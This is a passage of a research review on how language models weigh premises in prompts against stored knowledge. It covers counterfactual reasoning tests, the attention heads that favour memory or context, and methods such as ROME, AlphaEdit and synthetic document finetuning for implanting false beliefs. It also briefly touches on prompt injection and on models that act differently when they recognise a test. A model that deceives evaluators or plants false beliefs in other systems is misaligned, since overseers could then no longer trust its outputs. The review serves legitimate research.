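If the source is right 95% of the time and the model is right 99% of the time, the model should keep its answer when the two disagree, because the odds are about 5 to 1 that the model is right. If the model is right only half the time, it should accept the source's answer, because the odds are 19 to 1 that the source is right. It therefore makes sense for a model to hold on more firmly to famous facts, provided that it is more often right about them and the facts don't change.

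The content of a text is also evidence of how reliable it is. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing answers with ones of a different type, such as making the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, the guardian of the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a number or date, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training data. They point out that a model has good reason to doubt such a passage.

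In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions or false claims in a document or web page to control a model that reads it. Developers want models to resist these attacks, but training them to do so may have side effects. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another account of Gemini's doubts about the date, wondered whether such training caused the doubts. The published accounts don't confirm this.

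A document with an error can be dangerous even when the user supplies it unknowingly. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested this situation, starting from 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models usually answered correctly. A language model then wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer.

One question concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain the fluid pressing on his heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around his lungs. In one version, the user wants help using this document to expand personal study notes, and in another, to update an emergency department's treatment protocol.

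Luo and colleagues first gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with a false document. The models chose the document's answer most of the time, even though they knew the answers, and only about a third of their responses pointed out the conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

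When the task was to write notes or a protocol, a model could write the text, correct the error and tell the user where it had departed from the document, which was better than either obeying or refusing. GPT-5.4 did this more than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often declined the task. Only these two models were less willing to go ahead when the text was for official use.

Plausibility had the largest effect. The models pointed out nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of those in the most plausible ones. The models rated plausibility themselves, so experts might rank the documents differently. But if the pattern holds, models are least likely to warn users about the errors that users are also least likely to notice.

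## Working out what else would change

A model that accepts a false premise still has to decide which of its other facts the premise changes. This can be hard even in physics, where the rules are exact. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would the year have a different length? At present, a planet twice as far from the Sun feels a quarter of the pull. Under an inverse cube law, it would feel an eighth. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$, the two laws give these lengths for the year:

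$$T_{\text{square}} = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}}, \qquad T_{\text{cube}} = \frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Here $GM$ measures the strength of the Sun's actual pull, and $K$ measures its strength under the new law.

The premise doesn't specify $K$. If the Sun's pull at the Earth's present distance stays the same, then $K = GMr$, the two formulas agree, and the year keeps its length. But if the Earth's pull on the Moon stays the same instead, so that the month keeps its length, the Sun's pull on the Earth becomes about 390 times weaker, and the Earth drifts off into space, so there is no year.

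It also matters when the law changes. Under an inverse cube law, a planet can keep circling only if its orbit is a perfect circle, and the Earth's is slightly oval. Suppose the law changed suddenly but left the Sun's pull on the Earth the same at that moment. If this happened in early July, when the Earth is farthest from the Sun and moving slowest, the Earth would spiral into the Sun in about fifteen months. If it happened in early January, the Earth would leave the Sun for good. If gravity had always followed the new law, the planets would probably never have formed. People who disagree about the year may therefore agree about the physics but be assuming that different facts stay the same.

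### The nearest world

Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of such questions. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the nearest worlds in which A happens. The reasoner makes the premise true, changes as little else as possible, and sees what follows.

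This explains why an extra detail can reverse an answer. The match in Goodman's problem would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. The second premise includes the first, but the closest worlds where it is true are further from the actual world.

Lewis originally measured nearness by overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected with a story about President Nixon. In the story, Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles, but he never presses it. If he had pressed it, it seems there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the launch is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seemed to imply that there would have been no war.

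Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law matters most, followed by matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. In practice, this usually means keeping history unchanged until shortly before the premise, making one small change, and working out what follows under the laws of nature. A short circuit would need a second small violation, so the war still happens.

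The ranking doesn't settle every case. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss and the coin comes up heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won, but this assumes the coin would still have come up heads, even though the toss was a chance event that happened after you declined. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. His ranking also helps little with gravity, because a premise that changes a law everywhere already violates natural law on the largest scale, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer keeping the year to keeping the month.

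Sometimes the outcome differs among the nearest worlds. Suppose a fair coin was never tossed. If someone had tossed it, would it have landed heads? On Lewis's account, "it would have landed heads" is false, and so is "it would have landed tails". On Stalnaker's, neither is true or false. The best answer is that heads had a 50% chance. Alan Hájek argues that most everyday claims about what would have happened are false, because quantum physics leaves a tiny chance of bizarre outcomes, such as all the air escaping from an office. Others reply that these claims are unsettled, not false. A model can't get credit for either view on a test that accepts only "yes" or "no".

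### Rain, deserts and cacti

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models could work out what follows from a premise. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about what causes what. The table gives an example of each kind of premise and the scores of models without extra training for the task.

| Effect of the premise on stored knowledge | Premise | Question | Accuracy |
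|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

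The researchers tested GPT-4o, from 2024, with and without a chain of thought, and GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. When the premise contradicted what it knew, even GPT-5 Thinking did about as well as random guessing, which would get 50%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 examples with written reasoning. Its accuracy then rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, but rose only slightly when the premise contradicted what the model knew.

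A language model generated the contradicting premises. The researchers told it to name an effect opposite to the usual one, giving "Cancer -> Longer Life" and "Obesity -> Weight Loss" as examples. They used another prompt to extend chains of events with ordinary consequences. The expected answer about cacti, that rain favours them, follows such a chain, in which rain expands deserts and expanding deserts favour cacti.

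Chains of inference like this can fail. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. But it doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the second statement is about an American. Similarly, deserts suit cacti because deserts are dry, so if excessive rain somehow made deserts spread, the new ones might be too wet for cacti, whose roots rot in waterlogged soil. So a model that answered "no" may have reasoned more carefully about the premise than the examiner did.

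*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that what a reasoner should conclude from new information depends on its other beliefs, so an examiner needs to know a model's background beliefs before deciding that a surprising conclusion is a mistake. In this case, it would help to know what the model believed about cacti and water.

Disputed answers probably don't explain the whole result. If careful reasoners would reject the expected answer to a share $d$ of the questions, even a perfect model would score only $1 - d$. About half the questions would have to be as doubtful as the one about cacti for a perfect model to score 50%. Some questions of this type seem much less doubtful. If cancer lengthened people's lives, for example, it would presumably also increase the cost of their pensions.

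The fine-tuning result also suggests that contradictions really are harder than additions. A model can learn from 160 examples that the examiner wants it to follow the chain, and GPT-4o apparently did so for premises that added something new, but it still had trouble when a premise contradicted what it knew. However, the 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 fails. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, got 79% of short programs right when familiar operators swapped meanings, and those answers weren't open to dispute.

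### An artificial world with only one right answer

To study the problem without the effects of commercial training, Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, from scratch on an invented world made up only of entities and the relations that link them. If $a$ is linked to $b$ and $b$ is linked to $c$, the model can combine the two links to get from $a$ to $c$. Changing one link doesn't affect any other link, so each question has exactly one answer.

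Counterfactual questions in English have less definite answers. Another of the researchers' examples is "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" As with the Eiffel Tower, the answer depends on when the border moved. The artificial world has no history, so the model only has to follow the new link.

The researchers first trained the models until they could combine pairs of facts that they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned them on questions that each included a counterfactual premise. The premise changed the first of the two links in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest. The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This always works when the premise changes the second link, because that entity is then the answer. But accuracy stayed low on questions with an irrelevant premise,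 even though these were as common in training as each of the other two types.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models to write out the steps between ordinary facts, accuracy reached 100%, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged the models' memory. Accuracy also approached 100% on counterfactual questions, even the type the models did worst on, when the researchers mixed them into the original training. It rose faster when a special marker identified the counterfactual examples. Transformers can therefore learn when to override a fact and when to keep it, at least in a tiny world, but learning this after the original training seems much harder.

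The small models relied too much on the premise, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 had most trouble when they needed to set stored facts aside. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models rely more on stored facts because developers train them to be accurate. They didn't test this explanation, and the disputed answers in the first experiment make the contrast between the small and commercial models less certain.

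### The same text with unfamiliar names

A text can also describe the changed world so fully that the reader doesn't have to decide what else would change. Tighidet and colleagues did this in September 2026 with their real and invented versions of 100 Wikipedia articles. Each article had twelve questions and ten invented versions. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and names, and fifteen people checked the drafts. The annotation took about 200 hours, and almost half the questions or answers needed correcting.

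Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, and others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. The table shows overall accuracy on the real and invented versions. The fourth column covers only the reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers. The last column shows how often wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world answer.

| Model | Real version (%) | Invented version (%) | Drop on reasoning questions (points) | Errors matching the real answer (%) |
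|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

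All nine models, including the strongest, showed the familiarity effect. They did significantly worse on the reasoning questions in the fourth column when the text was unfamiliar. Claude's overall score dropped by 3.4 points, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors as on familiar text. Overall drops are smaller than those in the fourth column because the full test also includes questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the text can't answer. For eight of the models, the drop was largest on questions that needed neither arithmetic nor reasoning about dates. Tighidet and colleagues point out that models get a lot of practice with arithmetic during training, while other kinds of inference follow less regular patterns.

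Few of the models' errors seem to come from remembering the original article, as when a model reads about an invented space programme and gives the dates of Apollo. Only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real answers. The invented names might have hidden the resemblance, so the researchers also tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still 2% to 3%.

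This rules out recitation as the main cause of the errors, but memory could still be helping with the real articles. Their text agrees with the model's stored facts, so a model that misreads a sentence may still remember the right answer. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Llama 3.3 70B, without any documents, scored over 26% on questions designed to be unanswerable without them. The score measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. A gap between real and invented articles could therefore come from extra help with the real ones, extra difficulty with the invented ones, or both.

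Gu and colleagues built two matching worlds, one with real names and one with invented names, each with more than 6,000 linked pages. In the invented world, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Models had to combine facts from several pages or navigate from one page to another, and they did better with real names. Giving them access to the pages' contents reduced this advantage in some cases, but it persisted in both tasks.

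Unfamiliar names don't make every question harder. When the correct answer to a reasoning question stayed the same, only three of the nine models in the Wikipedia test did significantly worse on the invented versions. The researchers could estimate how often the original names appeared in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think, and the effect did not clearly grow with that frequency. But all the articles are about famous subjects, so even the less frequent names may have been familiar.

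When only some of the names and numbers in a text are replaced, the text contradicts what the model knows as well as being unfamiliar. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on such texts. Six were least accurate when between 50% and 80% of the items were invented, and slightly more accurate when all of them were. Claude's accuracy rose from 91.9% at 80% replacement to 92.3% at full replacement. These gains were all under one percentage point and could be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that a mixture of real and invented facts is harder than a wholly invented text.

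### Why more reasoning didn't close the gap

GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Raising it from low to medium improved accuracy by 3.5 points on the real articles and about 2.3 on the invented ones. Raising it to high lowered both scores by about 1.6 points. The gap between the real and invented articles was 3.1 points at the low setting and about 4.4 at the other two, but this difference could be due to chance.

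More reasoning can help a model catch mistakes unrelated to familiarity, such as a subtraction error or an overlooked sentence. Correcting these raises scores on both real and invented articles and leaves the gap between them about the same. The gap would close only if the extra reasoning helped more when the names were unfamiliar. It may even help more when they are familiar, because the model can check its steps against what it learned in training. The two OLMo models fit this explanation. On reasoning questions, the version trained to think before answering beat the other by 15.0 points on real articles and by 12.6 on invented ones. But Tighidet and colleagues don't identify the cause of the gap, and these comparisons can't establish it.

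### Open questions about history and science

People who ask "what if" questions rarely describe the changed world in full. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested six leading models on 220 open-ended questions from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and xkcd's *What If*. Just over half of the questions were about science and technology, and most of the rest were about history and society.

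None of the questions had a single correct answer, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to mark the explanations. It broke each response into claims and checked whether the response clearly supported the causal links between them. It also marked the response against a list of requirements for the question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two marks.

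OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55. The same six models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, an older collection of questions with counterfactual premises and short, fixed answers.

Among responses that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was missing or unsupported causal links, which appeared in 49% to 70% of these responses. Straying from the premise was less common, occurring in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring responses and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

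A prediction could score low without being wrong, because GPT-5.4, which did the marking, was told to reject any link that the response didn't make explicit, even a plausible one. The marking was fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order when it did the marking, and GPT-5.4's scores agreed well with human judgments, though not as well as the human judges agreed with one another.

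The requirements also make assumptions about which imagined world is nearest to the real one. One question was what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. A model predicted little effect on the outcome of the war but a large effect on women's later position in the armed forces. The response got half marks against the list of requirements. It got its lowest mark, 3 out of 10, because it didn't explain what earlier change would have led the armed forces to accept women as combat pilots.

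On Lewis's ranking, the nearest world matches ours until shortly before women begin flying in combat, so a late change of policy would be enough. But under the list, answers earn the most marks for describing a change with deep roots in American social history. When the change began affects the rest of the answer, because a country that had long accepted women in such roles would probably have objected less when they went to war. The model predicted fierce opposition from some families and politicians, which makes more sense if the policy changed late.

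## What happens inside the network when premise and memory disagree

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's answer alone whether it processed a premise incorrectly or processed it correctly but still used the stored fact. They can learn more when the model's weights are public, because they can record what each part of the network computes and switch parts off to see what changes.

### From a false statement to an answer

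A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, which serves as its running internal state. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, each list has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers, and each layer updates the lists in two ways. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately and supplies many of the stored facts. Both add to the state instead of replacing it:

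$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token. Since the state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or block adds to a particular token's score. They can also apply the same conversion after an earlier layer to see which token scores highest at that point.

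*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The stored answer is Apple and the stated one is Google. GPT-2 small ranked the stated answer above the stored one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

In the early layers, the stored answer scores highest at the subject, here "iPhone", where the first feed-forward block roughly doubles its score, while the stated answer scores highest at the word "Google". The model predicts the next word from the last token, "by", so attention heads have to move the information there. After the fifth layer, the stated answer starts to outscore the stored answer at that last token, mainly because a few heads attend to "Google" and raise its score.

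Two attention heads in the last two layers do the most to help the model choose the stored answer, "Apple". They attend to the stated answer, "Google", and lower its score, but they hardly raise Apple's. When Ortu and colleagues switched off both heads, the share of stored answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the weight these heads give to the stated answer by five, the share rose to 50%.

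Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and confirmed most of its results, but found a problem with the first step. Many of the prompts are about products whose names contain the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. In prompts about the arts, the stored answer was not strong at the subject. Other experiments support a role for early feed-forward blocks, but models also store facts elsewhere. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that itself turns countries into their capitals. Augenstein reports that removing most of the feed-forward neurons her group tested barely changed a model's predictions.

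Dotsinski and colleagues also give reason to doubt that GPT-2 was supposing the premise to be true. When they replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check", which should invite doubt, the model repeated the false statement slightly more often. When they turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the share of stored answers rose from 5% to 50%. So when GPT-2 appeared to accept the premise, it was often completing a repeated sentence.

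### The search for memory heads and context heads

The idea that particular heads favour one source goes back to Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" and measured how much each head favoured Warsaw over London. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 384 heads, one head consistently favoured the capital the model had memorised. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7, which reverses and weakens its effect, raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of answers from memory from 43% to 4%.

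Pushing the model toward stored answers was harder. Strengthening the head raised them only to about 50%. The head also promotes geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on questions about other subjects, such as who makes a product, both kinds of answer became less common. The head seems to supply place names rather than choose between memory and context.

Yu and colleagues called heads that favour the stored answer "memory heads" and heads that favour the stated one "in-context heads". Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, kept this distinction but called the second kind "context heads", and proposed a three-stage account. Early feed-forward blocks first add detail about the words in the prompt. Attention heads then bring the content of the question to the last token. Finally, memory heads fetch the stored answer while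 context heads fetch the stated one, and the conflict arises when the two meet. Part of the evidence comes from disabling components of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Disabling early feed-forward blocks changed the predictions a lot, whereas disabling late ones changed them little.

When Jin and colleagues switched off a few attention heads in eight models, the average share of answers about capitals that matched the model's memory rose from 50% to 94%. When they switched off different heads, the share that matched the premise rose from 50% to 89%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked on other questions, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers matching memory rose only from 42% to 53% for questions about which continent a place is in. These results suggested that a developer could identify the relevant heads once and use them to control whether a model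 follows its memory or the premise.

### Heads that switch roles

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* undermined that hope by changing how the prompt presents the false capital. The researchers first gave Gemma-2B, a small Google model, a single false sentence and found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer. These are memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition, since they lower the probability of the answer in the text. When the researchers replaced the sentence with a coherent passage supporting the same false answer, removing two of the four heads lowered that answer's probability, by 0.17 and 0.13, so those two heads had been raising it.

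A head can switch roles because its output depends on what earlier parts of the network have written to the state. For the same reason, combining changes that work separately is risky. With the coherent passages, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers changed the best head and to 0.24 when they changed the best three, but fell to 0.14 when they changed the best ten.

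Their remedy is to select only the heads that help with every type of conflict and run the model twice. The first run records those heads' normal outputs, and the second adds a scaled copy of them. This outperformed earlier methods in most of their tests but required twice the computation.

The heads' influence also varies with the subject of the prompt and the model. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two GPT-2 heads from the iPhone study, stored answers became the majority only for prompts about vehicles, computers and the internet. They found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, where changing the most influential ones raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. Their method may have missed important heads in that model, or the work may be spread over more heads.

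Further training seems to have much less effect than a change of prompt on which heads matter most. Gupta and Gupta (September 2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways, some of which made it follow contradicting text more often. They located the eight most important heads before training and again in six of the trained versions, and seven or eight were the same each time. None of the original eight was among the most important heads for recalling facts without a conflict. These results are compatible with role switching, because Gupta and Gupta varied the training but not the type of prompt.

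They also steered the model without picking out individual attention heads. They averaged its internal states when it followed the text, subtracted the average from when it followed memory, and added the resulting direction to the model's state. This raised the share of answers that matched the text by 11 percentage points compared with adding a random direction. In the version of the model that had learned to follow the text best, subtracting the direction lowered that share by 28 points. However, strong steering damaged the model's writing and produced more answers that matched neither the text nor its memory.

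### How small changes to the prompt tip the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated Yu and colleagues' test in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), using 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would mean that a larger model always gave it more often). This is partly because small models know less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the authors in the test even without a false statement, so they had no stored answer to give.

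Yu and colleagues had found that models are less likely to abandon stored facts about countries that appear often in their training data. The newer study found the same effect in 17 of the 31 models, but it disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. These may have been trained on enough text to store even obscure capitals firmly. Later training had no consistent effect. It raised the share of stored answers by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 and lowered it by 13 in those of Qwen3.

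The prompt's wording mattered more than any of this. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B never favoured the stored capital when the prompt continued with a question and "A:", but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Repeating the false statement once brought the share of answers that matched it to between 85% and 97% for every Pythia model.

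Inserting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of cases in which Pythia-2.8B gave the stated answer from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 39 points for one Ministral model. We may therefore learn little about a model in general from an attention head that appears to favour memory under one wording.

In all these families, the stated and stored answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The competition between them can continue into the last layer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in that layer that seem to hold back copying from the prompt. These "entropy neurons" mostly affect how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, and have less effect on which word is most likely. The researchers fixed twelve of them at their average value in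 Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. Given "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and then the start of the same sentence to complete, the model had written "English", but with the neurons fixed it wrote "Japanese".

Such switches were rare. When the researchers fixed these neurons, 0.4% of stored answers changed to the stated one, compared with 0.2% when they fixed random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the stated one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The neurons suppress copying, but they determine the outcome of very few conflicts between a stored fact and a stated one.

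### Why valid arguments and true statements look alike

Belief bias also involves two things that a model should keep apart, namely whether a conclusion follows and whether it is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looks for both inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether their conclusions were true. For each layer, the researchers averaged the internal state just before the answer and computed

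$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}, \qquad v_{\text{plausibility}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Each $\mu$ is the average state over cases where the model gave that answer, correct or not. The researchers compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In their two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for harmlessness and for whether one category includes another, at most 0.17 in absolute value. The overlap therefore doesn't arise just because both tasks have two possible answers.

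To test whether the overlap affects judgments, the researchers added the plausibility direction when a model had called an argument invalid and subtracted it when the model had called one valid. In some late layers, this reversed a large share of validity judgments. Adding or subtracting the validity direction also reversed judgments about truth. Belief bias tended to be greater in models and prompts where the two directions were more similar.

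This measure of bias is better than the ones that caused problems in the syllogism contests. It compares believable with unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averages the two differences, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" doesn't raise it. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348, meaning its accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher when belief and logic agreed.

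To reduce the bias, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal state during the truth task from its average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to its state while it judged validity. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed, rising from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its bias fell to 0.072, meaning its mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. Qwen3-14B's bias fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The same 96.7% is reported for that model with a chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

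The added difference comes from comparing two tasks with different instructions, so it may work by indicating which question the model should answer. That would fit GPT-4o's improvement when researchers told it to consider only the logical link. It would also mean that the method doesn't necessarily separate the two concepts themselves.

### What happens over a long chain of thought

Writing out a chain of thought reduced the bias of Qwen2.5-32B to 0.096 and that of Qwen3-14B to 0.014. Yet across the ten models, the two directions were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one, so the shared direction can't explain why writing out the reasoning helps. The researchers examined only the state just before the answer, and the improvement may come from something earlier in the text.

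The work on heads has much the same gap. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning models but limited them to ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) lets reasoning models write at length about a conflict, but it studies the text they produce, not their internal states. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined internal states during long chains of reasoning, in models that accept images as well as text. Signs of conflict were concentrated in the middle and late layers, and it was much easier to strengthen a model's existing preference for one source than to reverse it.

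A long chain of reasoning could help a model keep to a false premise, because each restatement gives the copying heads another place to read it. The effect of a single repetition on the Pythia models suggests this. But the same heads could also copy a mistake. If a model supposing that Paris is in Italy once writes that Paris is in France, both statements are in its context. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work on two ways a model can lose a stated fact. Its attention heads can fail to retain the fact, or its feed-forward blocks can overwrite it with the stored one. Either could happen at any token of a long chain.

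The small DeepSeek model that carried correctly in base 7 but then gave the base-10 answer would be a good case to examine. Its weights are public, so researchers could compare the attention heads active when it wrote "carry 1" with those active when it wrote 116. If the copying heads were still attending to the correct working when the model wrote 116, the stored base-10 habit must have outweighed that working. Otherwise, the model was no longer using its earlier calculation by the time it answered.

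## Making a model believe something false

Much of the difficulty described so far comes from a conflict between a premise in the prompt and a fact in the model's weights. Belief editing tries to avoid this conflict by putting the false premise into the weights. A model that had learned that Paris is in Italy could treat the question about the Eiffel Tower as ordinary geography, without pretending or reverting to the old fact. Researchers also want to use belief editing to correct outdated facts without retraining a model from scratch, and to study models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In each case, they need to know whether the model treats the statement as knowledge or has only learned to repeat it.

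### Three ways to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of making a model believe something false, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. For each false fact, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description gave background, evidence and consequences, so it could settle questions that the premise alone leaves open, such as whether the year changes length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

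The simplest method is a persuasive prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

The second method edits the weights directly. It goes back to ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, and treats part of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$, which represents the subject of a sentence, into an output vector that helps the model name the right object. To change the fact, an editor finds an output $v^*$ that would make the model name the new object, then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that $(W + \Delta)k = v^*$. The simplest solution is

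$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

This also shifts the output for any other input $k'$, by an amount proportional to $k^\top k'$, the overlap between the two inputs. Editing one fact about a person can therefore damage the model's knowledge of other facts about them. AlphaEdit, the newer method that Slocum and colleagues tested, restricts $\Delta$ so that it doesn't change the outputs for a large set of inputs representing facts to preserve.

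Synthetic document finetuning, the third method, continues the model's original training with invented text. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the false fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 such documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

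Document training doesn't specify which weights should change. If thousands of varied texts presuppose that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model can predict recipes, oven manuals and repair budgets better by learning that temperature. The variety seems to matter, because when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions about the fact just as well but used it less in other tasks. Making the sources look more or less credible had little effect.

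### When one fact changes, others should too

Changing one fact should change some others, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of changing who the singer Prince's sibling is. Suppose the edit makes it the tennis player Venus Williams. The model should then give "tennis player" as the sibling's profession. It should also name Williams when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is also Prince. Prince's mother should stay the same, but it's less clear whether Williams's should, because the edit doesn't determine which parent the siblings share.

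RippleEdits, a 2023 test, showed that editing one fact in a model doesn't reliably update related facts. MQuAKE, another test from that year, used questions that combined an edited fact with others, such as who the British prime minister is married to after an edit changes who holds the office. Edited models could usually recall the new fact but mostly failed these questions.

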